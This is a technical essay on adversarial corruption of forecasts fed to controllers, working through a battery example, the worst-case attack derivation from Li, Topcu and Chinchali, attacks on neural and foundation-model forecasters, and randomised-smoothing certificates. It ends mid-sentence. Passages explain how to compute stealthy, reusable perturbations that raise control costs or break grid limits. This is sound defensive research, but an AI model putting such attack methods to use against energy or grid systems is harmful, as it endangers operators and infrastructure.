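# Certified defences against corrupted time series: what a controller can recover by re-optimising

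## Controllers that plan on an outside forecast, and what it means to know it is corrupted

A controller is a rule, now nearly always implemented in software, that chooses actions for a physical system to limit a penalty that accumulates over time. Many controllers plan ahead, which requires forecasts of quantities they neither measure nor influence. The operator of a grid battery needs a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, and the operator of a mobile network needs one of where its users will be. These forecasts arrive as time series, with one value per hour or minute, often from somebody else's model. When the series is wrong, the controller optimises for conditions that do not occur. A certified defence is a planning method with a proven limit on the harm a wrong series can do, provided the error stays below a stated size.

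Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022) studied this arrangement, which they call input-driven control, in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*. Their controller reads its own state perfectly, and only the outside series may be corrupted. The attacker supplies that series, knows the controller's dynamics and cost function, and alters the values slightly. On real electricity demand data, the largest alteration they tried raised the battery controller's cost by 8,500% on average.

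### The battery

Their experiments supply a model small enough to work through by hand. Write x(t) for the battery's charge at hour t, measured from half full, so that x = 0 is where the operator wants it. This is the state. The action u(t) is the amount the operator discharges during the hour, and S(t) is the outside quantity. The charge moves as

x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t) + S(t).

The plus sign looks odd if S is demand, because demand should drain a battery. Flipping the signs of S and u together gives the more natural reading and leaves every cost unchanged. The cost is the sum of all the x² and u² terms, weighted equally. The x² terms penalise straying from half full, and the u² terms penalise wear from charging and discharging.

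The controller has the measured charge x(t) and a received value Ŝ(t) when it commits to u(t). The true S(t) acts on the charge only afterwards.

A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises a quadratic function of states and actions for a linear system, such as the battery. Li and colleagues stack all the actions into one vector and solve for it at once, from the starting charge and the entire received series. They describe the controller as observing its charge at every step, but their formula for the attacked actions includes no charge after x(0), so the plan is fixed in advance. Such plans also exist outside theory. The commercial battery in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) gets one 96-step schedule a day, computed on the assumption that tomorrow will look like today, and follows it without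 correction until the next.

Model predictive control (MPC), in the usual sense of the term, revises the plan. As *Battery-Swapping Station Operation Under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, MPC repeatedly solves a problem over a finite window and implements only the first action. Each new solve starts from the charge as measured, so the consequences of earlier errors enter the next plan. (The commercial battery's once-a-day schedule also goes by the name of MPC in its paper, so the label alone settles little.)

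A two-hour example is enough to show the difference. The charge starts at 1, the true series is (1, 1), and someone changes one of the two values by 1 before it reaches the controller. Regret is the cost incurred minus the lowest cost possible had the true series been known.

| What the controller does | Discharge, hour 1 | Discharge, hour 2 | Cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans on the true series (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
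| Receives (2, 1), keeps its plan | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Receives (2, 1), revises after hour 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Receives (1, 2), keeps its plan | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Receives (1, 2), revises after hour 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Ignores the forecast, assumes zero, revises | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 2.1 |

When the false value is in the first hour, the battery discharges too much and ends the hour at 0 instead of the planned 1. A controller that re-optimises from the measured charge halves its next discharge and reduces the regret from 1.4 to 0.9. It can't recover the rest because it has already taken the first action. When the false value is in the second hour, re-optimising doesn't reduce the regret. The charge after the first hour is 0.4, as planned, so the controller has nothing to correct until it has acted on the false value.

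The last row shows why a defence also has a drawback. A controller that ignores the forecast is unaffected by any forgery, but its cost is 2.1 on every day like this one, attacked or not, which is more than either forged value costs here. The nominal cost is the cost on days without an attack.

Regret in the table is measured against an operator who knew the true series from the start. The control literature also uses the word for a comparison with an easier standard, the best fixed policy within a certain family, chosen in hindsight. Asgari and Neely (2026), in *Online Constrained Control of Storage Systems via Simplex Disturbance-Action Policies*, use this second meaning. They study a storage system that, like the battery, must act before the current arrival is known, and prove that regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps.

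### The question left open in 2022

Li and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to produce certified defences. Supposing that "we know an adversarial source is perturbing the timeseries", they wanted to find out how a controller can "adjust its optimization parameters to retain its original control cost and actions". The phrase "optimization parameters" could cover the weights in the cost, the limits, the length of the window, or the series itself, which the paper elsewhere counts among the parameters of the control task. The goal also combines two things, the original cost and the original actions, and a controller could retain one without the other.

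Suppose the controller receives (2, 1) and knows that the first value may be off by as much as 1 in either direction. The truth could be (1, 1), (2, 1) or (3, 1), for which the best first discharges are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6. Because the controller must choose one discharge before it knows the error, no defence can guarantee that it recovers the original actions exactly. A defence can guarantee a limit on the distance from the best action. In this case, discharging 2.0 is never more than 0.6 away from the best first action.

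Achieving nearly the same cost is easier, because the cost changes little near its minimum. In Li and colleagues' derivation, regret grows with the square of the gap between the actions taken and the best actions, so halving the gap throughout cuts the regret to a quarter.

The question as worded leaves out constraints, meaning hard limits on charge or power, which is strange because half the paper's attacks target them. Suppose the controller that received (2, 1) must never let the charge fall below 0.5. Its plan meets this limit because it expects a charge of 1 after the first hour, but the actual charge falls to 0. Such a breach may not show up in the cost. When Li and colleagues aimed their attacks at the largest action or at the total energy moved, costs did not necessarily rise. Ordinary forecast error can also break constraints. *Battery-Swapping Station Operation Under Forecast Uncertainty*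 cites a benchmark on stationary batteries by Kumar and colleagues, in which planning on the average forecast could lead to broken constraints. A fixed reserve prevented some of these violations but left capacity idle.

There are therefore three aims: taking the same actions, keeping the cost nearly the same, and still meeting the constraints. A method can do well on one and badly on another.

### What there is to know about an error

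"Know" in the question is also vague. A controller that knows somebody is tampering with a series may have a little or a lot of information about the tampering, and the defences available to it depend on how much it has.

The controller may know how large the error can be. This is usually written as a bound δ on the difference between the received and the true series, measured in some stated norm. Li and colleagues use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared hourly errors. Their largest bound on the electricity data was 20 over 120 hours, which permits a single hour to be wrong by 20 or every hour to be wrong by about 1.8. They justify assuming a bound on the grounds that an attacker wants to get past human inspection and anomaly detectors. That is reasonable for describing an attack, but a defender who adopts the same δ is making an assumption about how careful the attacker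 will be, and every guarantee built on δ depends on that assumption.

Read literally, the 2022 question describes a controller that knows the forecast contains an error but has no idea how large it is. The controller then has no largest error to prepare for, so it must decide how far to trust the forecast.

The controller may instead know where the error is, for example, that the price feed is compromised and the demand feed is sound, or that the values for one particular evening are forged. The size of the error then hardly matters, because the controller can discard the suspect values and plan on the rest. It still performs worse than it would with the correct values.

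Finally, it may know the error itself, after the fact. This one comes free with the battery. Rearranging the equation for the charge gives

S(t) = x(t+1) − x(t) + u(t),

and once the controller has measured x(t+1), everything on the right is known. In the case where it received (2, 1), the charge went from 1 to 0 while the battery discharged 2, so the true value was 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 and the received value was too high by 1. Every past error comes to light exactly, one step late. Future errors do not come to light at all.

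Estimating past disturbances from recorded states and inputs is standard in control theory. *Towards data-driven stochastic predictive control* (2022) does this when the disturbances have not been measured directly. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019) builds on the reverse relation, that the policy in use and the outside disturbances so far completely determine the state. How well the estimation works depends on a few conditions that the battery satisfies.

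- The controller must read its own charge correctly. If each reading can be off by ε, the recovered value of S can be off by 2ε.
- There must not be too many outside series for the states available. If demand and solar output both feed one battery, the charge reveals only their sum.
- The series has to act on the state. A price changes what the charge is worth and leaves the charge alone, so a forged price shows up on the bill and nowhere in the equation above.

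Learning of an error an hour late lets a controller repair its state, but is otherwise of little use against an unrestricted attacker, because a source can send a hundred correct values and then a forged one. It can be very useful when the controller also knows a bound on the error. Suppose the controller that received (2, 1) knows that δ = 1 for the two hours together. The error of 1 in the first hour uses up the whole allowance, so the second value must be correct.

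### Proof against survival

A certificate is a proven bound on how far an output, a cost or a constraint can move for every error within a stated limit. The common alternative is to attack a defence with the best methods available and report how it held up, which covers only the errors those attacks produce. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) makes the same distinction between robustness measured with actual attacks and formally verified robustness.

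Testing finds the worst damage seen so far, but the true worst case may be worse. A certificate gives a figure that the true worst case cannot exceed. Past defences give reason for caution about tests. One early family of defences for neural networks, known as obfuscated gradients, hid the slope information that attackers used to find harmful changes. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) recounts that Athalye and colleagues later got past these defences.

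*Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) proves that a battery run by a neural network stays within its charge limits whatever the network's weights, because a safety filter corrects each action. The paper also reports a measured result, without a proof, that regret rose by less than 4% as forecast noise went from 0 to 30%. This was measured under noise rather than attack, and a deliberate error of the same size could increase regret more.

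A certificate for a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, can guarantee that the answer stays the same when the input is corrupted. A forecast is a number and will nearly always change a little, so *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* gives the natural equivalent as an interval that the prediction cannot leave. Certifying a controller also requires working out what that interval implies for its cost or its limits.

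A certificate is little achievement by itself, since even an undefended controller can have one. Li and colleagues' formula for the worst attack on a fixed, unconstrained plan covers every error within δ, and for the two-hour battery with δ = 1 it bounds the undefended controller's regret at about 1.9. The controller that ignores its forecast has an even simpler guarantee, since no forgery changes its cost. An operator would want both a low certified bound and an acceptable nominal cost, which is much harder to achieve.

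### What the three did next

Li, Topcu and Chinchali do not appear to have published an answer to their own question. Li's dblp page (*Po-han Li*, last updated in February 2026) lists no later title on certified defences for time series, and a joint paper would appear there. Topcu's ML Anthology page (*Topcu, Ufuk*) lists 56 papers, none with such a title, though it covers only machine-learning venues. Li's recent papers concern multimodal retrieval and video captioning.

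Their next joint paper, *Differentially Private Timeseries Forecasts for Networked Control* (Li, Chinchali and Topcu, 2022), uses similar equations for a different problem. It keeps the same kind of controller and defines regret as the extra control cost caused by a wrong forecast. The errors now come from several forecasters who add random noise to protect private data, and the controller pays them to add less. Dividing the payments and weighting the forecasts well cut the expected regret by factors of 2.5 and 2.7 compared with an even split. But this result is an average over noise whose distribution the controller knows, and an attacker need not draw errors from a known distribution.

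*Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali, 2022) is the closest to a follow-up, though it shares only Chinchali with the earlier work. It notes that the earlier work had not used its attacks to improve the decision process, and tries to do so through training. One neural network forecasts, while a second alters the history that the first one reads to raise the eventual control cost, and is penalised for large alterations. The two train in alternation until neither can improve by a small change. One of the test problems reuses the battery's parameter values, but requires the state to track the series. On series noisier than those in training, the resulting forecaster did 50.81% better than one trained with random noise, and on unusually fast lane changes by human drivers it did 30.14% better. On ordinary test data, its control cost was slightly higher.

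Agarwal and colleagues base their claim of robustness on these experimental gains. They note that their examples lack concavity in the adversary's choices, which would have given a guarantee. Their method hardens the forecaster and leaves the controller's optimisation unchanged, whereas the 2022 question was about the controller.

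## How a small forecast error becomes a large control cost

A controller that uses the forecast as given optimises as if the received series Ŝ were the true series S. For a linear quadratic regulator that fixes its whole plan in advance, Li and colleagues give a short derivation of the exact increase in control cost that results.

### From forecast error to regret

Let u be the vector of actions for all T hours. The charge at any hour is the starting charge plus a running sum of outside values, minus a running sum of discharges. The squared terms in the cost therefore multiply out to

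J(u) = uᵀWu + 2k(S)ᵀu + a constant.

The matrix W (written K in the 2022 paper) depends only on the dynamics and the cost weights. The vector k(S) depends on the starting charge and linearly on the series, so adding an error e to the series adds He to k, where H is a fixed matrix.

Setting the slope of J to zero gives the best plan for the true series, u* = −W⁻¹k(S). The controller received Ŝ, so it computes û = −W⁻¹k(Ŝ) instead. Subtracting one from the other removes the starting charge and leaves

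û − u* = −W⁻¹H(Ŝ − S).

The action error is linear in the forecast error, so a forecast twice as wrong makes every discharge in the plan twice as wrong.

The regret depends on the square of the action error. Because the slope of J is zero at u*, it equals (û − u*)ᵀW(û − u*). Putting the action error into this expression gives

regret = (Ŝ − S)ᵀΨ(Ŝ − S), where Ψ = HᵀW⁻¹H.

Ψ is the sensitivity matrix. Its diagonal entries are the regret from an error of 1 in a single hour, and the other entries show how errors in different hours add to or offset each other.

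An attacker whose error may have L2 size at most δ wants the direction in which Ψ produces the most regret. Li and colleagues find it with Lagrange multipliers. At the maximum, Ψ applied to the error must point along the error itself, which makes the error an eigenvector of Ψ, and the regret is then δ² times the matching eigenvalue. The attacker picks the largest eigenvalue, ψ₁ (λ₁ in the paper), and its unit eigenvector v₁:

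largest regret = δ²ψ₁, reached at Ŝ = S + δv₁ and at Ŝ = S − δv₁.

The result does not depend on the true series or the starting charge. So an attacker who knows the battery and its cost function can compute the damaging error once, without seeing any demand data, and reuse it every day. Even an undefended controller has the certificate δ²ψ₁.

### Two hours, then five days

For the two-hour battery, W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and H has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −1). If the received values are too high by e₁ and e₂, the formulas become

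- error in the first discharge = 0.6e₁ + 0.2e₂
- error in the second discharge = 0.2e₁ + 0.4e₂
- regret = 1.4e₁² + 1.6e₁e₂ + 0.6e₂².

The first and last terms of the regret are the 1.4 and 0.6 that the battery lost earlier, when only one value was wrong at a time and it kept its plan. The middle term matters when both values are wrong. If both are too high by 1, the regret is 3.6, compared with a total of 2.0 when the errors occur separately. If one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the regret is only 0.4. The first hour's error carries over into the battery's charge, so discharging too much in that hour leaves the battery low, and doing so again leaves it lower, whereas an opposite mistake refills it.

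The eigenvalues of Ψ are 1.894 and 0.106. The worst direction is (0.851, 0.526), where both errors have the same sign and the first is larger, because an early error affects the charge for longer. The mildest is (0.526, −0.851). Over two hours, a random error of size 1 adds 1.0 to the control cost on average, and the worst error of that size adds 1.894, less than twice as much.

Over longer plans it makes an enormous difference. Li and colleagues remark that ψ₁ is generally large when Ψ is a large matrix, and for this battery it has a closed form. Let

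g = 1 / (4 sin²(π / (2(2T+1)))),

which is the most that adding errors up hour after hour can multiply their squared size. Then ψ₁ = g²/(1+g).

| Hours in the plan | Regret from the worst error of size 1 (ψ₁) | Average regret from a random error of size 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.894 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 50 | about 1,033 | about 25 | 41 |
| 120 | about 5,884 | about 60 | 98 |

The control cost grows with roughly the square of the horizon when forecast errors are worst-case, but only in proportion to the horizon when they are random, because random errors partly cancel as they accumulate in the battery's stored energy.

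With δ = 20, the worst forecast error for the 120-hour plan overstates the first hours by about 2.6 each and tapers smoothly to almost nothing by the end. Each hour, the controller discharges an extra amount nearly equal to that hour's error, so by the last hour the charge is about 198 below where the best plan would have left it. These figures apply only to plans fixed in advance, because a controller that revised its plan from the measured charge would start correcting after the first hour.

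### What the 2022 experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested the formula on two sets of series, with the battery starting at a charge of 1. The first set contained 50-step series generated by ARIMA processes, a standard statistical model in which each value depends on recent ones, with randomly chosen parameters. The second contained 120-hour stretches of hourly electricity demand in 2015 from American Electric Power, part of the PJM grid in the eastern United States. For each series, they compared the cost of planning on the true values, on values with the worst error added, and on values with a random error of the same size.

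| Series | Error bound δ | Average rise in cost from the worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 50 steps | 0.3 | 7.4% |
| Synthetic, 50 steps | 1 | 82% |
| Synthetic, 50 steps | 3 | 740% |
| PJM demand, 120 hours | 2 | 85% |
| PJM demand, 120 hours | 7 | 1,000% |
| PJM demand, 120 hours | 20 | 8,500% |

In both sets, the increase in cost is almost exactly proportional to δ², so an error ten times larger produces about a hundred times the increase. The worst errors raise the cost significantly more than random errors do (p < 0.01, Wilcoxon test). In the earlier table, the ratio between their increases at the same error size is 98. A random error of size 20 should therefore raise the cost by about 87%, roughly the same as the worst error of size 2.

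The 8,500% figure depends on the cost of an ordinary stretch, because the regret for a given δ is the same on every series. Here the regret is 400 × 5,884, or about 2.35 million, so the ordinary cost must be around 28,000. That implies a typical hourly demand of at least 15 in the units of the data. The forged series is then wrong by up to a sixth in the early hours, always in the same direction. An operator could reasonably expect to catch a forecast that runs a sixth too high for a whole day, though Li and colleagues describe such changes as minuscule to the human eye, which may be true on a plot full of daily peaks. The smallest attack, δ = 2, is more worrying because it would be hard to tell from ordinary forecast error. No hour is wrong by more than about 2%, and the cost still rises by 85%.

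### Errors aimed at a limit

The formula with Ψ needs a quadratic cost and no active limits. Most model predictive controllers have limits, and their optimal plans then have no neat expression. For this wider class, in which the cost and constraints are convex and the dynamics linear, Li and colleagues approximate the attack. The attacker first chooses a target to push up, which can be any smooth function of the actions. Solving the control problem on the true series gives the plan, and differentiating the solution shows how each action would respond to a small change in each forecast value. The chain rule turns this into the gradient of the target, and the attacker moves the series a distance δ along it:

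Ŝ ≈ S + δ × (gradient scaled to length 1).

The experiments used two targets, the largest single action and the total energy moved (the sum of the absolute actions). On the PJM data, with δ at 2, 7 and 20, the largest action rose by 5.5%, 20% and 53% on average. At δ = 20 every case had reached the controller's limit on the action, so the 53% partly depends on that limit. Total energy rose by 1.2%, 4.3% and 12%. The paper's abstract gives 13% for energy on real demand, but the body gives that figure for the synthetic series. Both increases are roughly proportional to δ, as expected for actions, while the increases in cost grew with the square of δ.

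The paper acknowledges that the approximation fails where the gradient is zero, because the method then returns the true series unchanged. This happens with the most obvious target, regret, which is at its minimum when the forecast is correct. Li and colleagues suggest taking repeated steps with a more sophisticated optimiser, and regard second derivatives of such solutions as an open research topic. For a defender, the more important limitation is that a single step along a gradient need not find the worst error. The 12% and 53% increases that an attacker can achieve therefore can't serve as certificates, since a stronger attack might achieve larger increases within the same limits.

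Attacks on the actions also differ in shape from attacks on cost. The method altered only a short interval around the hour of the largest action to raise that action, but shifted almost every hour to raise total energy. In the battery example, a short attack can go unnoticed in the accounts because it adds little to the cost. For a 120-hour plan without limits, the most effective error of size 1 against the discharge in hour 60 falls almost entirely within two hours either side and raises that discharge by about 0.52. Since so few hours are wrong, little error accumulates in the charge, and the regret is about 220 instead of 5,884. With δ = 2 on the PJM data, this would add about 1 to the discharge and only about 3% to the cost. An operator watching the bill would probably attribute the increase to an ordinary bad day, even if the extra discharge had overloaded a cable.

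A false series can also leave the controller with no plan that meets all its limits, or with a plan that only appears to meet them. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes the second problem in a local grid recovering from an outage. An attacker alters external inputs to the load forecast, such as weather data, and the operator plans the restoration from that forecast. The plan can be infeasible under the actual load, and the restoration can fail.

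Checking totals offers some protection, but attackers can plan around it. *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (2025) considers an attacker who shifts load between points on a grid to raise the cost of dispatching generators or violate power-flow limits, while keeping the total load the same to avoid attention. In the battery example, an operator could similarly verify total demand over the five days. This rules out the worst direction, in which every hour is wrong the same way. The worst remaining error has a ψ of about 1,460, which is a quarter of the original but still 24 times the random average.

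### Misleading the forecaster instead

An attacker who cannot replace the series that reaches the controller can instead target the forecasting model, because small changes to the past data it uses can change its output.

The idea predates the 2022 paper. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, studied forecasters that predict the next value from a weighted sum of recent ones. Their attacker nudges the real quantity at each step so that the forecasts follow a path the attacker chooses. With linear dynamics, finding the optimal nudges is itself a linear quadratic regulator problem, with the attacker as the controller. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, showed that altering the past of a few related series can be enough to corrupt a forecast, even if the target series' own history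 is untouched. An operator who checks only the demand record may therefore miss the tampering.

How far a forecast moves depends heavily on what the attacker may change. A forecaster reads a sliding window of history, so the same past hour enters many successive forecasts. Earlier attacks altered that hour differently each time, which nobody tampering with a stored record could do. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) allows only one alteration per value, of at most 10%, and keeps it the same in every window. An attacker with full knowledge of the model raised the mean squared error of four modern neural forecasters by an average of 25.7% for electricity consumption, 10.9% for transformer data and 9.5% for road traffic. Alterations computed on one model and applied to another raised the error by 8.0%, 6.5% and 2.1% respectively.

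These effects are modest compared with those reported for time-series foundation models, which are large forecasters that are trained on data from many fields and predict new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them on eight datasets. With full access to TimesFM, they raised its error by 15 to 49 times its clean value, depending on the dataset. The same attack raised the error of TimeMoE by only 4% to 81%, and that of UniTS by 6% to 146%. The averages include attacks that altered every point in the input, so they are poor evidence about the effect of tiny errors. The relative measure also exaggerates the damage when the clean error is very small, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

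TimeMoE may be less resistant to attack than it appears. On electricity data, the full-access attack, which follows the model's gradients, raised its error by 19%, while an attack that only queries the model raised it by 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's internal routing disrupts the gradients, which would make this another case of obfuscated gradients.

The targeted attacks matter more for a controller. They steered the forecast towards a chosen shape (flipped, scaled, drifting, or offset over a few steps) rather than making it as wrong as possible. Changes to the overall shape succeeded more often than changes to a short segment. This is a problem for the battery because its most expensive forecast error is a broad, slowly tapering shift.

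Other studies have found similar effects. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked forecasters built on language models, including GPT-4, and found that deliberately chosen errors worsened the forecasts far more than random noise did. Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, gave the attacker only a limited store of past data and let it choose when to attack. The attack multiplied the prediction error by up to 2.42 while acting in fewer than 10% of time steps.

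Some published attacks alter the input too much to be good evidence about stealthy ones. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured altered inputs against the series' variance on three energy datasets. In the mildest of six settings, the squared alteration was 2.4 times that variance. TimesFM's forecast moved by 0.66 on the same kind of scale, so the model damped the disturbance in that case.

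A forecast error raises the control cost only if it changes the decision. *Mind the Intention* (2026) reviews several studies in which it did, including attacks on load forecasts that raised dispatch costs and attacks on solar forecasts that undermined secure grid operation. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, traced the error from a forecaster's inputs to a factory's electricity bill. They trained a neural network to forecast German day-ahead prices and used its output to schedule a flexible production process, which saves money by producing more when electricity is cheap.

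One attack on the network's inputs pushed the price forecast as far from the original as possible. Another tried to mirror the day's prices around their mean, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first caused two to three times as much forecast error, but the second cost the factory more. The factory must make a fixed amount each day, so adding the same sum to every hour's price changes the expected bill but not the best schedule. For the battery, by contrast, a shift in one direction across all hours is close to the worst possible error. A bound on the size of a forecast error is therefore of little use without knowing which directions of error the controller is sensitive to.

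The factory also differs from the battery in that its scheduling problem is linear, so the best schedule stays the same until prices change enough to make another one cheaper. Small forecast errors can therefore leave its costs unchanged, whereas any error in the battery's demand forecast raises costs. Kortmann and Cramer judged that alterations of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation might escape a human observer, and within that range flexible scheduling kept about 90% of its savings. With alterations five times as large, the mirror attack wiped out the 8.3% that the most flexible plants would otherwise have saved on electricity, because their flexibility made them more responsive to false prices as well as true ones.

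## Certifying the forecaster by adding noise to its input

An attacker who can alter only the forecaster's input history can affect the controller only through the forecast. If no alteration within a stated size can move the forecast by more than r, the regret formulas give a limit on the extra cost in terms of r. Neural forecasters do not come with a usable r. Randomised smoothing provides one for almost any model by changing how the operator runs it, without retraining or access to its internals.

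The operator makes many copies of the recorded history, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in every copy, and runs the forecaster on each one. The controller then receives the mean, the median or the whole distribution of the results. Researchers first used the technique for classifiers, where the output is the most common answer across the copies. Below, η bounds the L2 norm of the alteration to the history, while δ bounds the error in the series that reaches the controller.

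### Two overlapping bell curves

Noisy copies of the true history form a cloud around it, and noisy copies of the altered history form a cloud of the same shape, centred up to η away. The clouds differ only along the direction of the alteration, so comparing them reduces to comparing two bell curves with standard deviation σ whose centres are, at worst, η apart. At that distance, the curves share 62% of their area when η equals σ.

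This overlap limits how far the mean can move. The noisy copies can be drawn in pairs, one from each cloud, so that the two copies in a pair coincide 62% of the time, the most the overlap allows. Coinciding copies produce the same forecast. In the other 38% of pairs, the forecasts differ by at most R, the full range of the forecaster's outputs. The mean therefore moves by at most 0.38R. For other sizes of alteration, 0.38 is replaced by 2Φ(η/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

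The problem with this bound is that it depends on R. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection as Regression* that a few extreme outputs can shift a mean a long way, and that there is no bound if the outputs have no limit. They propose using the median instead.

Suppose 84% of the noisy copies of the true history give a forecast below some level. An alteration to the history shifts the Gaussian cloud of copies, which can reduce this share. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, the share falls most when a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the copies with lower forecasts from those with higher ones. A boundary with 84% of the cloud behind it lies one σ from the centre, because Φ(1) = 0.84. An alteration of size σ towards the boundary therefore moves the centre onto it, and half the copies still give a forecast below the level. So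 the median forecast cannot rise above the old 84th percentile and, by the same argument in reverse, cannot fall below the old 16th. In general, after an alteration of size η, the median stays between the old percentiles Φ(−η/σ) and Φ(η/σ).

The certificate for the mean can be much looser than the one for the median. Suppose an hourly demand forecaster can output anything from 0 to 30, but its forecasts on noisy copies of today's history follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. With η = σ, the certificate is 11.5 in either direction for the mean and 0.5 for the median.

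The operator computes these percentiles from the received history, which may already contain the alteration. Because the true history lies within η of the received one, the percentiles still bracket the smoothed forecast that the true history would have given.

Smoothing does not protect a linear forecaster, such as an autoregressive model that takes a weighted sum of recent values, because the noise averages out and leaves the forecast unchanged. The median certificate then equals η times the L2 norm of the weights, which is exactly the largest change in the forecast that an alteration of size η can cause. The certificate therefore measures the forecaster's sensitivity accurately, but smoothing does not reduce it. Smoothing makes a forecast more robust only where the model has steep local slopes that an attacker could exploit, because averaging over nearby inputs flattens them.

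Chiang and colleagues built their method for object detectors, where it certifies each coordinate of a bounding box separately. An operator can do the same with each hour of a forecast. They also place a denoiser in front of the detector. The certificate still holds because it applies to any pipeline, and it tightens if the denoiser brings the outputs closer together.

### Certifying a whole forecast distribution

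Many forecasters output a probability distribution for each future hour. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness for these forecasters using the Wasserstein distance, which for two forecasts of one quantity is the average gap between their matching percentiles. If an attack raises every percentile of tomorrow's demand by 2, the distance is 2. A forecaster is robust at a given history if every alteration to that history smaller than η moves the distribution for each future step by less than a stated distance. A controller can use this bound directly, because the mean forecast never moves further than the Wasserstein distance.

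The algorithm needs a forecaster that can generate sample paths, which are possible futures drawn from the forecaster's distribution. The algorithm adds noise to the history, draws one path, and repeats. The pooled paths are the smoothed forecast.

To bound the distance, write G(y) for the probability that the smoothed forecast falls below y. For each level y, this is an average over noisy copies of a number between 0 and 1, so the bell-curve argument applies. Under a very small alteration, G(y) changes at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(G(y)))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The Wasserstein distance is also the area between the two cumulative curves, and adding up the changes over all levels gives

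distance per unit of alteration ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(y))) dy.

If the smoothed forecast is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, then G(y) = Φ((y − m)/s). The integrand becomes φ((y − m)/s), which integrates to s, so the bound is s/σ.

The spread s includes the forecaster's own uncertainty as well as the scatter caused by the noise, which makes the bound loose for small σ. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 times the last value, with an uncertainty of 1. An error of 1 in the last value moves its forecast by 0.8, but the bound is 2.15 when σ = 0.5 and 0.94 when σ = 2. More noise only widens this linear model's forecast, but it can make a neural forecaster's predictions much worse.

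The bound is also local, because it gives the rate of change only for vanishingly small alterations. For larger ones, Yoon and colleagues' guarantee uses a much looser constant that grows with the length of the history. With 96 hours of history and demand around 15, that constant is at least about 147/σ, compared with 0.5/σ for a Gaussian forecast with a spread s of 0.5. Chiang and colleagues' argument removes most of this gap because it works for every percentile, not only the median. When the smoothed forecast is Gaussian, an alteration of size η moves each percentile by at most sη/σ, so the Wasserstein distance is also at most sη/σ, however large η is.

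Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a recurrent neural network that forecasts one step at a time. They attacked exchange rates, daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, road traffic and electricity consumption. They measured the size of an attack by the L2 norm of the relative changes, so on the 96-hour electricity histories a size of 1 allows a change of about 10% in every value. They trained a second set of models on data with added noise. The table gives the error in the last forecast step as a percentage of the actual values, first without an attack and then under an attack of size 1.

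| Data | DeepAR | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Trained with noise and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 3.6 → 21.0 | 4.3 → 19.2 | 2.2 → 11.7 | 2.3 → 9.9 |
| M4 daily | 6.2 → 37.6 | 6.5 → 32.7 | 5.6 → 21.9 | 5.5 → 19.4 |
| Traffic | 18.3 → 43.5 | 22.9 → 38.9 | 17.9 → 37.8 | 21.3 → 34.8 |
| Electricity | 9.3 → 40.3 | 9.3 → 40.1 | 8.6 → 30.6 | 8.6 → 30.7 |

Smoothing alone helped modestly under large attacks on three of the datasets and made almost no difference on electricity, where the smoothing noise was a fifth as large. Training with noise helped more in every row, but it provides no certificate by itself. Yoon and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy under small attacks as slight, which understates it in some cases. Even without an attack, smoothing raised the error in the first forecast step from 14.6% to 19.6% on traffic and from 0.8% to 1.5% on exchange rates.

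These are all measured errors. The paper doesn't calculate its certificate for any of the four datasets, but a rough estimate is possible for electricity, where σ was 10% of each value. If the smoothed forecast also had a spread of about 10%, the bound on how far an attack of size 0.2 could move the mean would be 20%. The measured attack of that size raised the error by about 4 percentage points. At size 1 the bound would be 100%, which is too loose to be useful to a controller.

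Forecasters that feed each prediction back in as input are also vulnerable to a forged newest reading. Yoon and colleagues add noise to that reading and to the predictions that follow, and prove that later forecasts change by at most a constant times the size of the forgery. The constant compounds with each step, so if each step has a sensitivity of 0.5, the bound 24 steps ahead is about 5,600 times the original error. On electricity data, doubling the newest reading changed the later forecasts by 8.8% without the added noise and 8.7% with it. When the new reading was correct, the noise increased the change from 1.7% to 4.4%.

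### Tolerances, trimmed averages and slopes

General regression certificates can also cover forecasters, though their guarantees come in different forms. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user set a tolerance for the output and a probability P of staying within it. Suppose a share p of noisy copies give an acceptable output. Then a single noisy run stays acceptable with probability at least P for every alteration up to

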